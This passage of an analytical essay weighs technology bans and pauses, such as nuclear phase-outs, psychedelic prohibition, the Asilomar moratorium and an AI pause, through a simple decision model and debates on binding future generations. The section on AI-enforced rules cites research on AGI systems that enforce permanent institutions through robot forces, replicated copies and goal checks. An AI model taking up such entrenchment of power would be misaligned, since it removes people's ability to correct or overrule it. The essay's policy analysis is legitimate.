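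The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Barnett acknowledges that some moratoriums ended quickly, including the one on recombinant DNA. Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests among those that became permanent, because states later codified it in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, which makes this moratorium a better example of competition ending a pause. The treaty came only after some of the heaviest testing of the Cold War.

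#### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Barnett's main example is Germany. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, the German government shut its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months, but they never reopened. Within months parliament voted to close every reactor in the country, and the last three shut in 2023.

The policy predated the moratorium, however. Gerhard Schröder's government had agreed a gradual phase-out with the plants' operators in June 2001, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) recounts. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, a few months before Fukushima. In 2011 Germany went back to an earlier plan that had an organised movement behind it. The case supports Barnett's warning that people who want a permanent ban may take over a temporary one, but it is weaker evidence that pauses become permanent when nobody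 intends them to.

Germans are now arguing about whether to return to nuclear power. *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, describes the phase-out as a policy once considered irreversible. In March 2026, the far-right party AfD proposed restarting nuclear power, against firm resistance from the generation that campaigned to end it. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), a group of former plant managers and other nuclear experts, who obviously sympathize with the industry but also know the plants, told the government that reactivation is technically feasible.

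Germany's parliament could repeal the phase-out by an ordinary vote, so the legal obstacle is small, but the practical obstacle grows as operators dismantle the reactors. A repeal in 2040 might do little more than allow the country to start again from nothing. An estimate of r should therefore count a repeal only if it comes while successors can still use the technology or rebuild the means to use it.

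#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Its text required a conference then to decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. In 1995 the members chose to continue it indefinitely, without taking a vote.

In this case, governments deliberately made a temporary prohibition open-ended. They met on the date the treaty had set, made the decision openly, and kept the right to withdraw.

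The decision changed what happens if nobody acts. Before 1995, the members had to agree on an extension for the treaty to continue. Now it continues unless they end it or individual states leave. If attention fades as Freitas-Groff found, this change matters a good deal, even though the withdrawal clause is the same.

#### Nuclear bans that governments repealed

Other governments have lifted nuclear bans. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that had forbidden new reactors and required existing ones to close after 40 years. In 1983 Wisconsin banned new nuclear plants until there was a federal facility for their waste, among other conditions. No such facility has opened, but the state legislature repealed the ban in 2016.

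More repeals may follow. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reported in December that pro-nuclear parties were set to lead in Spain, which left Germany as the big open question.

These cases show that legislatures can reverse a technology ban after two or three decades, but capacity can be lost in the meantime. Three of Belgium's seven reactors had already closed by the time of the repeal.

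Cases like Belgium's probably give too optimistic an estimate of r for a worldwide ban on something that nobody has built. Throughout their own ban, Belgians could see reactors running in neighboring France. Companies in other countries maintained the necessary skills, and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave voters a new reason to care. Under a global ban on superintelligence, there would be no foreign example and no established industry lobbying to lift the ban.

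### Postponement that never ends

A ban could become permanent even if nobody ever wanted it to. One mechanism Bostrom gives is that people keep putting off lifting the ban because they weigh the immediate discomfort far more heavily than the later benefits, like a swimmer hesitating at the water's edge.

The other mechanism doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Suppose the people with influence over the launch are always fairly healthy and not very old. They can expect to live for decades, so it suits them to wait while others make the technology safer. By the time they are old and might want to go ahead, a new cohort is in charge and has its own reasons to wait. The launch therefore never happens, even though each cohort makes a sensible choice for itself.

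How much this reduces r depends on whether the reluctance grows. Suppose leaders review a ban every ten years and, although they know the technology is good, have only a 10% chance of lifting the ban at each review. The ban then has a 59% chance of surviving five reviews and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Somebody will almost certainly lift it eventually, though perhaps after several generations have gone without the benefits. But if the chance of lifting it halves after each review, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the ban has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The chance might fall like this because of Barnett's sudden leap, or simply because people get used to the ban.

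#### Would competition end it?

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over the timing. A pause by one leading developer ends when rivals catch up, but a government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlive its purpose if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

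Barnett argues that, without something like a world government, competition would break any long pause on AI. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, though most governments would gain from doing so, and a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder as computation got cheaper, and Barnett notes that its price has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban on hardware raised prices by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress might cancel the increase.

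This is compatible with Barnett's claim that pauses tend to be self-extending, because individual governments may keep renewing their own bans while developers elsewhere ignore them. A pause that held everywhere would need very strong enforcement, which Barnett thinks might mean a global police state.

Competition does little to preserve a considered choice, because a state that breaks a ban to get ahead of its rivals doesn't first establish that the technology is good. Competition therefore makes release more likely whether the technology is good or bad, and an assessor who raises r because of it should also raise their estimate of the risk of wrongful release.

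#### Would people change their minds?

Successors might instead end a pause because they no longer support it. One reader replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly rather stop pausing than accept totalitarian rule. If so, the most oppressive bans would be the least likely to last. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century.

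Public opinion can also shift in favour of a ban. Barnett suggests that after centuries under a stable world regime, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. No historical case can test this, because no regime has controlled the world for centuries. But the nuclear repeals show that opinion can recover over a few decades, at least where people have a pressing reason to reconsider and can see the technology working somewhere else.

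### Rules that AI could enforce

Every way out of a ban so far depends on people. Voters change their minds, officials refuse orders, leaders die, and rival states break agreements. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this dependence. The paper assumes an AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

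They go through the main reasons governments have fallen. Foreign powers have invaded, but a world government would have no foreign rivals. Ageing leaders have given way to successors with different views, but software doesn't age. New technologies have favoured new values, but this would matter less once a single coalition could defeat any challenger. Soldiers have sided with rebels, which could not happen if loyal AI systems did the soldiers' work.

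William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), sets out how a dominant power could use such systems to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by making all military and police robots obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
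4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Human institutions have no such check, because later judges have only the text and their own opinions. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

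Copying also protects the stored goals. If a system keeps several copies of its data and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

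They mention a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as one goal such an institution might pursue. It could presumably enforce a ban on mirror bacteria too. It could even enforce a ban on superintelligence, because the argument requires only roughly human-level AI.

If the enforcer's instructions included no way to end the ban, r would be close to zero. Even if successors knew for certain that the technology was good and nearly all of them wanted it, that would give them no power over the enforcer. This is the model's unliftable ban, which is worth nothing however high q is.

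Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible and do not say whether it is likely. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a goal. They are more confident that information can be preserved than that this problem can be solved or drift prevented. They also accept that very few people might choose to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

But the founders would not have to make that choice all at once. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. A ban could become harder to lift in the same way, with each extension used to strengthen enforcement of the next. An estimate of r based on the early years, when repeal still needed only a majority vote, would then be much too high.

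The same technology could also keep a ban reversible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. An AI that enforced a ban on those terms would have to stop when voters told it to, and r would again depend mostly on voters.

An assessor can account for this possibility by assigning it a probability. Suppose r would be 0.5 under ordinary politics, but there is a 20% chance that, before successors act, an AI-run institution takes over enforcement and leaves them no way to lift the ban. The overall r is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the second worked example, that is too low for the ban to be better than immediate release, even if successors are certain to learn the truth.

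## Check whether learning continues under the ban

People who can easily lift a ban still need a reason to do so. If the banned technology is good, q is the chance that they discover this while the ban stands. Like r, q depends on the period.

### Passive and active learning

People learn some things about a technology even if nobody works on it, which economists call passive learning. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the sulphur it released cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, so climate scientists learned something about solar geoengineering without running an experiment. Active learning requires somebody to work on the technology. To find out whether a drug relieves depression, for example, researchers have to give it to depressed people.

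An estimate of q should start with what successors would need to know to call the technology good, and how they could learn it. Suppose passive learning has a 20% chance of settling the matter within 50 years, and a full research programme has a 75% chance. If the two are independent and the ban doesn't affect research, q is 1 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.8. Now suppose the ban makes it only 40% likely that anybody runs the programme. The chance that research settles the matter falls to 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and q falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44.

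In the second worked example, a ban needs q × r above 0.5, so an r of 0.65 is enough if q is 0.8. If q is 0.44, the product stays below 0.5 even if successors are certain to lift the ban once they know (r = 1).

### What the ban forbids

| The ban forbids | People can still learn from | They can no longer get |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Theory, laboratory work and small trials | Evidence from widespread use |
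| Development as well | Theory, and tests on parts or close relatives of the technology | Evidence from a working version |
| All experiments as well | Theory, simulations and natural events | Tests of whether the theory is right |
| Theory and publication as well | Natural events and private thought | Nearly anything that depends on sharing results |

A ban on deployment alone seems to do little harm to learning, but some facts can be discovered only through widespread use. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of producing at least one case. A legislature that insists on ruling out such a risk before it allows the drug may be asking for evidence that only use can provide.

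A ban on use can also slow research that it officially allows. Schedule I of the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists may study these drugs, but they need a separate and more onerous registration, as R Street Institute's *Safer solutions how designating substances as Schedule I harms research* explains.

The number of papers published under a ban may not show how much the ban has impeded research. Filter's *Over 4,000 Cannabis Studies Published in 2025, Amid Rescheduling Wait* reports that researchers published more than 4,000 papers on cannabis that year, when the drug was still in Schedule I. Yet the University of Michigan's *What does cannabis 'rescheduling' mean for science and society?* reports that this classification made rigorous, controlled studies very difficult. Some of the 2025 papers examined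 what happened in places that had legalised the drug, such as Canada, which would have been impossible under a worldwide ban.

### Psychedelic research after 1970

The 1970 Act also put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, in Schedule I. Psychiatrists had spent much of the previous two decades testing LSD as a treatment for alcoholism, anxiety and depression. These drugs are the best case for estimating q because the ban is old, research has collapsed and recovered under it, and historians have examined the records.

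Solmi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A century of research on psychedelics*, counted papers on these drugs and some others, including ketamine and MDMA. Output peaked at 174 papers in 1971, then levelled off at about 130 a year for most of the next two decades. By 2021 it had reached 1,538. (The count more than doubled between 1990 and 1991, but this is probably because the database they used began to include abstracts in its searches.)

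The fall from 174 to 130 was only about a quarter, but clinical trials of LSD and psilocybin stopped altogether in the mid-1970s and didn't restart until about 2000. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of how people feel in the days and weeks after taking a psychedelic, found seven eligible publications from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. Scientists kept writing about the drugs, but for 25 years they hardly ever ran studies that could show whether the drugs helped anyone.

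Psychedelic research has recovered quickly. In *A Molecule-Resolved Bibliometric Analysis of PubMed-Indexed Psychedelic Research (2015–2025)*, Pastuszak, Jakuszkowiak-Wojten and colleagues (2026) found 12 papers on psilocybin from 2015 and 194 from the first ten months of 2025.

#### How much of the fall did the law cause?

The usual explanation for the decline in psychedelic research is prohibition. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* (Petranker, Anderson and Farb, 2020) says that prohibition suppressed publication for decades, and Scientific American's *End the Ban on Psychoactive Drug Research* says that national laws and international conventions stopped research on these drugs.

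The dates don't fit this very well. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, uses Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files to show that the largest fall came in April 1966, four years before the Act, when Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped sponsoring research and the number of approved American projects dropped from 70 to nine. The FDA had thought all 70 worthwhile, and it worked with two other federal agencies to keep some research going.

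Oram attributes much of the decline to a law unrelated to psychedelics. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required anyone testing a new drug on people to file detailed evidence with the FDA. Only Sandoz, the manufacturer of LSD, had much of this evidence. Harold Abramson, a psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951, asked Sandoz for the data so that he could sponsor his own research. Sandoz refused because it intended to remain the only sponsor. Abramson couldn't get his application through, even though no government had banned his research.

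Research also continued after 1970. Hall notes in *The 21st Century Revival of Therapeutic Research on Classic Psychedelic Drugs* that federal funding lasted into the mid-1970s and that a group in Maryland carried on until 1979. The state then stopped funding the group, partly because of public concern about Army and CIA experiments with LSD and partly because of quarrels within the group. By then, senior scientists were warning younger ones that working on the subject could damage their reputations.

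In *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, Passie and van Elk (2026) reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977 and concluded that most found no improvement lasting beyond a few weeks. Some of the decline may therefore have been the ordinary loss of interest in a treatment that doesn't seem to work.

The revival happened while the drugs were still in Schedule I, which is further evidence that the law was not the whole explanation. A scientist who had obtained federal permission to give people DMT, another psychedelic, described the process in *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991). The regulatory hurdles were daunting enough to deter investigators, but a persistent applicant could overcome them. Hall credits much of the revival to a small group of determined researchers. They relied largely on philanthropists, because the US National Institutes of Health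 funded no clinical trials of psychedelics between 2006 and 2020, according to a review that Passie and van Elk cite.

The law probably did more to delay the recovery of LSD research than to cause its decline. Ketamine offers a comparison, because doctors could lawfully use it as an anaesthetic throughout. Pastuszak and colleagues found that research on ketamine had grown steadily over five decades, and a form of it is now an approved treatment for depression. The comparison is imperfect, since ketamine also had a manufacturer, a medical market and none of LSD's reputation, but a ban takes away some of these advantages. An estimate of q for a new ban should therefore include the ban's indirect effects on funding, supply and careers, even if its text explicitly permits research.

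#### What the case implies for q

Over the first 25 years of the ban, q was close to zero for any medical benefit that only a clinical trial could establish, but over 60 years it may be quite high. Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026) reported in December that the FDA had still not approved psilocybin, though it had received one application to use it for major depression. The government was also proposing to let manufacturers produce more psilocybin, citing demand for clinical trials.

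Fifty-six years after the Act, nobody knows for certain whether the ban withheld a good medicine. If it did, most of the patients who could have benefited in 1970 are dead, and the delay factor β should reflect that.

The ban may also have affected which questions researchers asked. Solmi and colleagues describe the early research as mainly concerned with safety. Studies of harm are useful, but successors could read many of them without learning that a drug cures anything. When a government funds research on a banned technology mostly to document its dangers, q will be lower than we would estimate from the budget.

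### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Research on recombinant DNA recovered much faster from its moratorium. In 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause experiments such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them.

At the Asilomar conference, scientists agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and the insulin went on sale in the early 1980s.

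Unlike in the psychedelic case, the moratorium covered only a short list of experiments, so laboratories, careers and funding survived it. The people observing it also wanted to get back to work, so they had good reason to design safeguards quickly. Ali remarks in *The Science and Politics of Moratoria* that a call for a moratorium can even attract money.

However, the biologists learned rather little about the danger during the pause. They agreed on how to proceed without knowing how dangerous the experiments were, and most of the reassuring evidence came later, from doing the experiments under containment. Asilomar is therefore an example of active learning that a longer or broader ban would have prevented. It would be a poor model for any technology where the first contained experiment might cause the disaster.

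### Skills that disappear

Successors may also need skills that nobody wrote down. In a 1995 paper on whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing them depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with someone who already has it. Designers told them that judgement took years to acquire. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the experienced people would retire without training anyone, and a later government would have to reinvent much of what they knew, even if it had the documents.

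The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, around 1989 and needed more in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who understood it had left. The new material didn't work properly at first, because the original process had left in an impurity that nobody had realised was essential.

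The engineers eventually succeeded, so lost skills can usually be rebuilt, though with delay and expense. In the model, the time needed to rebuild them lowers β. It can also lower q if successors need the skills to find out whether the technology is good.

Written knowledge can fade too. Passie and van Elk complain that modern researchers tend to dismiss the psychedelic trials of the 1960s and 1970s as badly designed, though many were careful by the standards of their time. When psychedelic research revived, researchers returned to the single high dose, although the old trials had mostly found that its benefits didn't last.

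Supporters of a ban may welcome this loss of skills. If the technology is dangerous, the loss protects people from a government or terrorist group that would break the ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi were interested in whether it could help nuclear disarmament last.

### When research would make the ban unenforceable

Research, like the release of a technology, can't be undone. Once someone has published a cheap way to make a dangerous technology, a ban on making it may be impossible to enforce, and future generations then lose the option to refuse it.

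The model can include this. Let u be the chance that permitting research makes the ban unenforceable, in which case somebody releases the technology whether it is good or bad. A ban that permits research is then worth:

(1 − u) × q × r × G + u × (G − H)

In the first worked example, G is 50 and H is 100. Suppose r is 0.5, and q is 0.6 if the ban permits research and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ban is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 without research and 15 − 65u with it, so permitting research is better as long as u is below about 15%. If the possible damage were 10,000 instead of 200, u would have to be below about 0.2%.

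In the second example, permitting research is better whatever u is, because even an uncontrolled release has a positive expected value. The case for banning research is therefore strong only for technologies whose expected value looks negative on present evidence, and it is strongest for potentially catastrophic ones.

### When a later generation would misuse the answer

In the two-period model, which assumes a single planner, information can never make that planner worse off. But if one generation does the research and another acts on it, the first may reasonably prefer that nobody learn the results.

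Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017), in *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?*, a paper from economists at Kiel and climate scientists elsewhere, work this out for solar geoengineering with three generations:

1. The first decides whether to research it.
2. The second decides how much to spend on cutting emissions.
3. The third lives with the climate that results and decides whether to use geoengineering.

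If research shows that geoengineering is safe, the second generation has less reason to cut emissions, because the third will have a remedy. But the remedy is only partial. It doesn't stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, for instance.

Some invented figures that meet the model's conditions show how this can go wrong. Suppose the second generation can prevent severe climate change entirely by spending 100. If it doesn't, the third generation suffers damage of 300, or 150 if geoengineering is safe. The chance that it is safe is 50%. The second generation counts the third's losses at 55% of its own, while the first generation, looking at both from further away, thinks it should count them at 97%. (These weights correspond to discount rates of 2% and 0.1% a year over 30 years, which Quaas and colleagues take from two well-known climate economists.)

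Without early research, the second generation expects average damage of 225. It counts this as 124, so it spends the 100. If it knows that geoengineering is safe, it expects damage of only 150, counts this as 83, and spends nothing. The first generation counts that damage as about 146 and would much rather the second had paid. If research shows that geoengineering is harmful, the second generation pays as before. From the first generation's point of view, even free research therefore raises the average loss from 100 to about 123.

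Quaas and colleagues find that this can happen only if two conditions both hold. The generations must weigh the future inconsistently, as they do here (hyperbolic discounting), and the extra emissions cuts the second generation makes after bad news about geoengineering must not make up for its slackness after good news. If either condition fails, free research is always worth doing. They also find that research makes eventual use of geoengineering more likely, which critics call a slippery slope, but that this is not in itself a reason to avoid research.

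The model is therefore a narrow exception, and it supports research bans less than it first appears to. The second generation in the example is better off with the information, which saves it 100. The first generation's only objection is that its successors care too little about later generations. That may be true, but a ban would keep the successors ignorant in order to control what they do.

### AI research during a pause

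Opponents of an AI pause argue that it would stop the research needed to end the pause safely. Safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what fails. A pause would confine them to existing models, and some problems may appear only in stronger ones. Opponents point to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and worked mainly on theory, much of which proved of little use.

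That comparison was stronger in 2023, when critics were objecting to a pause at the level of GPT-4. Researchers in a pause today would have far more capable models to study, and plenty left to learn about them. But successors could understand every existing system thoroughly and still be unsure whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as the training of large models. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that a single 2017 paper set off the development of today's language models by making it practical to train them on specialised commercial chips. If another advance made it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, enforcement would have to become much more intrusive and would fail sooner. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about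 algorithms in private, but they guess that a ban on publication would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

In the model's terms, critics of a pause worry that q is low, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that u is high, and both could be right. The critics add that safety research is almost inseparable from research on making AI more capable. If so, a ban on algorithm research would stop much of the safety work, but exempting safety work would allow some of the advances that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

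Some work seems separable. Researchers can examine how an existing model reaches its answers, or test whether it deceives its users, without inventing a more efficient way to train the next one. A pause that allowed this research would keep q well above zero while adding relatively little to u.

How much further to go depends mainly on G and H. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so for them even a tiny u outweighs a large gain in q. Someone who thinks gradual progress is fairly safe will think a research ban gives up most of the learning to prevent something that would probably have gone well.

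## Decide whether one generation may bind the next

Somebody could object that the people who passed a ban had no right to make rules for people not yet born. Estimates of G, H, q and r can't answer this dead-hand objection, because it is about who may decide. It applies even if the ban is worth more than release, is easy to lift and leaves scientists free to keep learning.

### Jefferson's 19 years

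In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked James Madison whether one generation may bind the next. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* starts from a premise that Jefferson took to be self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use somebody else's property and keep what it produces. A person with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but doesn't own the trees.

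Jefferson reasoned that if people could burden their land with debts forever, they could spend the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Heirs usually pay a dead relative's debts, but only because the law requires it. No such law governs relations between one generation and the next, so Jefferson compared them to two independent nations.

Jefferson first worked out how long a debt could last by imagining a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years at the start, but for only one year at the age of 54. Because real populations change daily, he then used a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year, whose members died at the ages in the table, would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of those alive at any moment would be dead in 18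 years and eight months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

He applied the same limit to constitutions and laws, arguing that each expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 81 and the same number turned 21 each year, half of today's adults would be dead in 30 years. A 2027 ban on mirror bacteria would lose its authority in 2046 by Jefferson's figure, or in 2057 by the 30-year figure.

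Jefferson expected the objection that successors can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that a power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because citizens can't easily assemble, their representatives may be corrupt or unrepresentative, and factions can block a proposal. People therefore find it easier to control a law that lapses than one they have to repeal. Freitas-Groff's evidence that narrowly passed policies tend to survive for decades supports his answer.

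But Jefferson's own rule doesn't give everyone a say. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes may have to live under it for 19 years without having voted on it. Jefferson tolerated that much binding, so his argument is about how much binding to allow.

### Paine and Madison on the power of repeal

Thomas Paine made a narrower objection in *Rights of Man* (1791). A century earlier, the English Parliament had promised that the people and their posterity would submit to William and Mary for ever, and the politician Edmund Burke still treated that promise as binding. Paine called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies" and replied that no parliament or generation could ever have had the power to bind posterity for ever.

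Paine thought that an old law stays in force because living people consent to it by choosing not to repeal it. He could therefore have accepted Tennessee's ban on solar geoengineering however old it became, whereas Jefferson would have let it lapse. Both would have rejected a ban that nobody may repeal.

In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison considers constitutions, laws that a legislature can't revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He argues that a constitution that lapsed regularly would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that the country might find itself without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed, he adds, property rights would lapse too. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over who should own what.

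Laws that a legislature can't revoke at will, such as those that create public debts, are the closest of these to a permanent ban. Madison argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A country that borrows to repel an invasion also protects its descendants, so it may fairly leave them part of the bill. Madison thought the United States took on its debt mainly for the benefit of posterity. The living should only have to ensure that the burden they leave their successors doesn't exceed the benefit.

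A supporter of a technology ban could adopt this test, counting the catastrophe the ban prevents as the benefit to successors and the good technology they go without as the burden. An unliftable ban then passes if H is at least as large as G, which holds in the first worked example but not the second. The comparison with a war debt is imperfect, though, because people can usually tell whether an enemy has conquered them, while successors may never find out whether the ban saved them from anything.

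Madison's broader answer to Jefferson was tacit assent. If people leave a law in place, others may assume they accept it. Madison doubted that any society could do without this assumption. Otherwise, people who came of age would not be bound even by majority rule until they had expressly agreed to it.

Tacit assent is a good defence of an ordinary statute but a poor defence of an entrenched ban. If a third of the legislature can block repeal, the ban's survival may show only that a third of the members want it. If nobody can repeal the ban, its survival is no evidence of what people think of it.

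Madison didn't reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He hoped it would serve as a "salutary curb" on people who might otherwise impose unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors.

### Two complaints about a binding rule

Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, separates two complaints about constitutions that are very hard to change. One is that they may leave later people worse off, which Tremmel calls the forgone welfare concern. The other is about generational sovereignty, which a generation has if it has "a realistic chance to live under constitutional provisions of their own choosing". The same two complaints apply to a technology ban that is very hard to lift:

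| | Successors want to lift the ban | Successors are content with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The ban benefits them | They can't have their way, but they are better off | Neither complaint has much force |
| The ban harms them | Both complaints apply | They lose the benefits without realising it |

Critics of permanent bans usually have the bottom left case in mind, where successors have learned that the technology is good but a rule made by dead people stops them from using it. The case below "content" on the right occurs when q is low. Nobody is frustrating these people's wishes, but they might have wanted something different if they had known more.

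People who care about sovereignty and people who care only about results disagree about the top left case. The successors want to release something that would hurt them, and an entrenched ban prevents it. In the model, this counts entirely in the ban's favour. But Tremmel argues that even a beneficial rule can impose one generation's will on another.

Tremmel asks whether successors who benefit from a ban and are content with it are really unfree if it only stops them from doing something they don't want to do and shouldn't do anyway. Anyone who thinks they are still free can accept an entrenched ban for as long as successors agree with it.

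Dorf's *The Aspirational Constitution* uses an example to show why good results don't answer the sovereignty complaint. Suppose a constitution gives absolute power to a very wise queen and her equally wise descendants. Their subjects might be better off than under elected governments, but the constitution would be a gift to them only if democracy were a bad thing.

A person who cares about sovereignty might therefore choose a ban that successors can lift, rather than an entrenched one, even if the entrenched ban has a slightly higher expected value. How much expected value to give up for this is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the model.

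### Should legislatures be able to bind their successors?

By long tradition in Britain and the United States, one legislature can't bind the next. Even if a statute requires a two-thirds majority for repeal, a later legislature can repeal it by a simple majority.

In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures should be allowed to entrench statutes. They point out that legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign treaties or go to war, and that a later legislature can't undo a war that has been fought. If these acts are acceptable, Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to single out entrenchment, which might be useful when a country needs to make a lasting commitment.

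Critics replied that entrenchment would let a temporary majority protect its policies from the voters who later voted it out. John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky defended the traditional rule against it on democratic and constitutional grounds. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They would allow a legislature to require a supermajority for repeal only if it had passed the law by the same supermajority.

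In a legislature of 100 members, Posner and Vermeule's proposal would let 51 members pass a ban that takes 67 votes to repeal. If 66 members later wanted to lift it, they would fail. McGinnis and Rappaport would require 67 votes to pass the ban too, so a party with a narrow majority couldn't entrench its own preferences. But 34 members could still block repeal, even after all 67 who voted for the ban had died.

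Wide agreement when a ban is adopted is some evidence that the ban is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence 50 years later, when people may know things that none of the original voters knew.

### Ulysses and the mast

Another defence of entrenchment compares a country that adopts a constitution to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and drowning. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged to be freed. Writers on precommitment, including Stephen Holmes and, in his early work, Jon Elster, have used stories like this to argue that people can serve their own goals by limiting their later choices. On this view, a country that bans superintelligence while it is thinking clearly protects itself from a moment of greed or panic.

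The obvious problem with the Ulysses comparison is that he bound only himself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster reconsidered it and emphasised that constitution writers are often trying to bind other people. Tremmel accepts precommitment within a generation but not between generations, because the later generation never asked to be bound.

Because generations overlap, the comparison with self-binding fails gradually. On the day a ban takes effect, every adult it binds was alive to take part in the decision. By Jefferson's figures, half of them will be dead after 19 years and nearly all after 60. Self-binding can therefore justify a ban for a decade or two, but not for centuries.

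Jeremy Waldron's objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) applies from the day a ban is entrenched. Ulysses wanted to protect his own clear judgement from a spell, but citizens disagree in good faith before and after the vote, so entrenchment protects the winning side's judgement from everyone else's. People who later change their minds after a proper debate may have learned something. If they discover that mirror bacteria are harmless, for example, their judgement is not impaired as Ulysses's was under the spell.

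The story also supports only a temporary restriction. The crew had wax in their ears, so they couldn't have heard Ulysses even if he had given them a good reason to untie him. This did little harm because they untied him as soon as the ship had passed the island, whereas a permanent ban would be like keeping him tied to the mast for the rest of the voyage.

### Protecting successors from their own lapses

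Some lawyers defend entrenchment as protection against moral decline. Dorf quotes the American judge Antonin Scalia's fear that societies may "rot" over time. A generation that values free speech, for example, might entrench it for the benefit of descendants who value it less.

Dorf is unconvinced, because each generation has its own idea of rot. Many practices that Americans now cherish would have looked decadent to the people who wrote their constitution. Entrenched rights have also sometimes failed in emergencies. Dorf cites the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone, who identified six periods, from the near-war with France in the 1790s to the Vietnam War, in which the United States restricted civil liberties too much. A government that felt threatened enough might break a technology ban in the same way.

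Some better arguments for entrenchment don't assume that the present generation is wiser than later ones. Dorf suggests that majorities may undervalue rights at all times, including when they adopt them. Majorities may undervalue remote dangers too, since people alive today may be tempted to take a technology's benefits and leave the risks to their descendants, who will face the same temptation. A rule that makes it harder to release a technology than to restrain it could correct for this. We would need separate evidence to know whether later generations will judge well.

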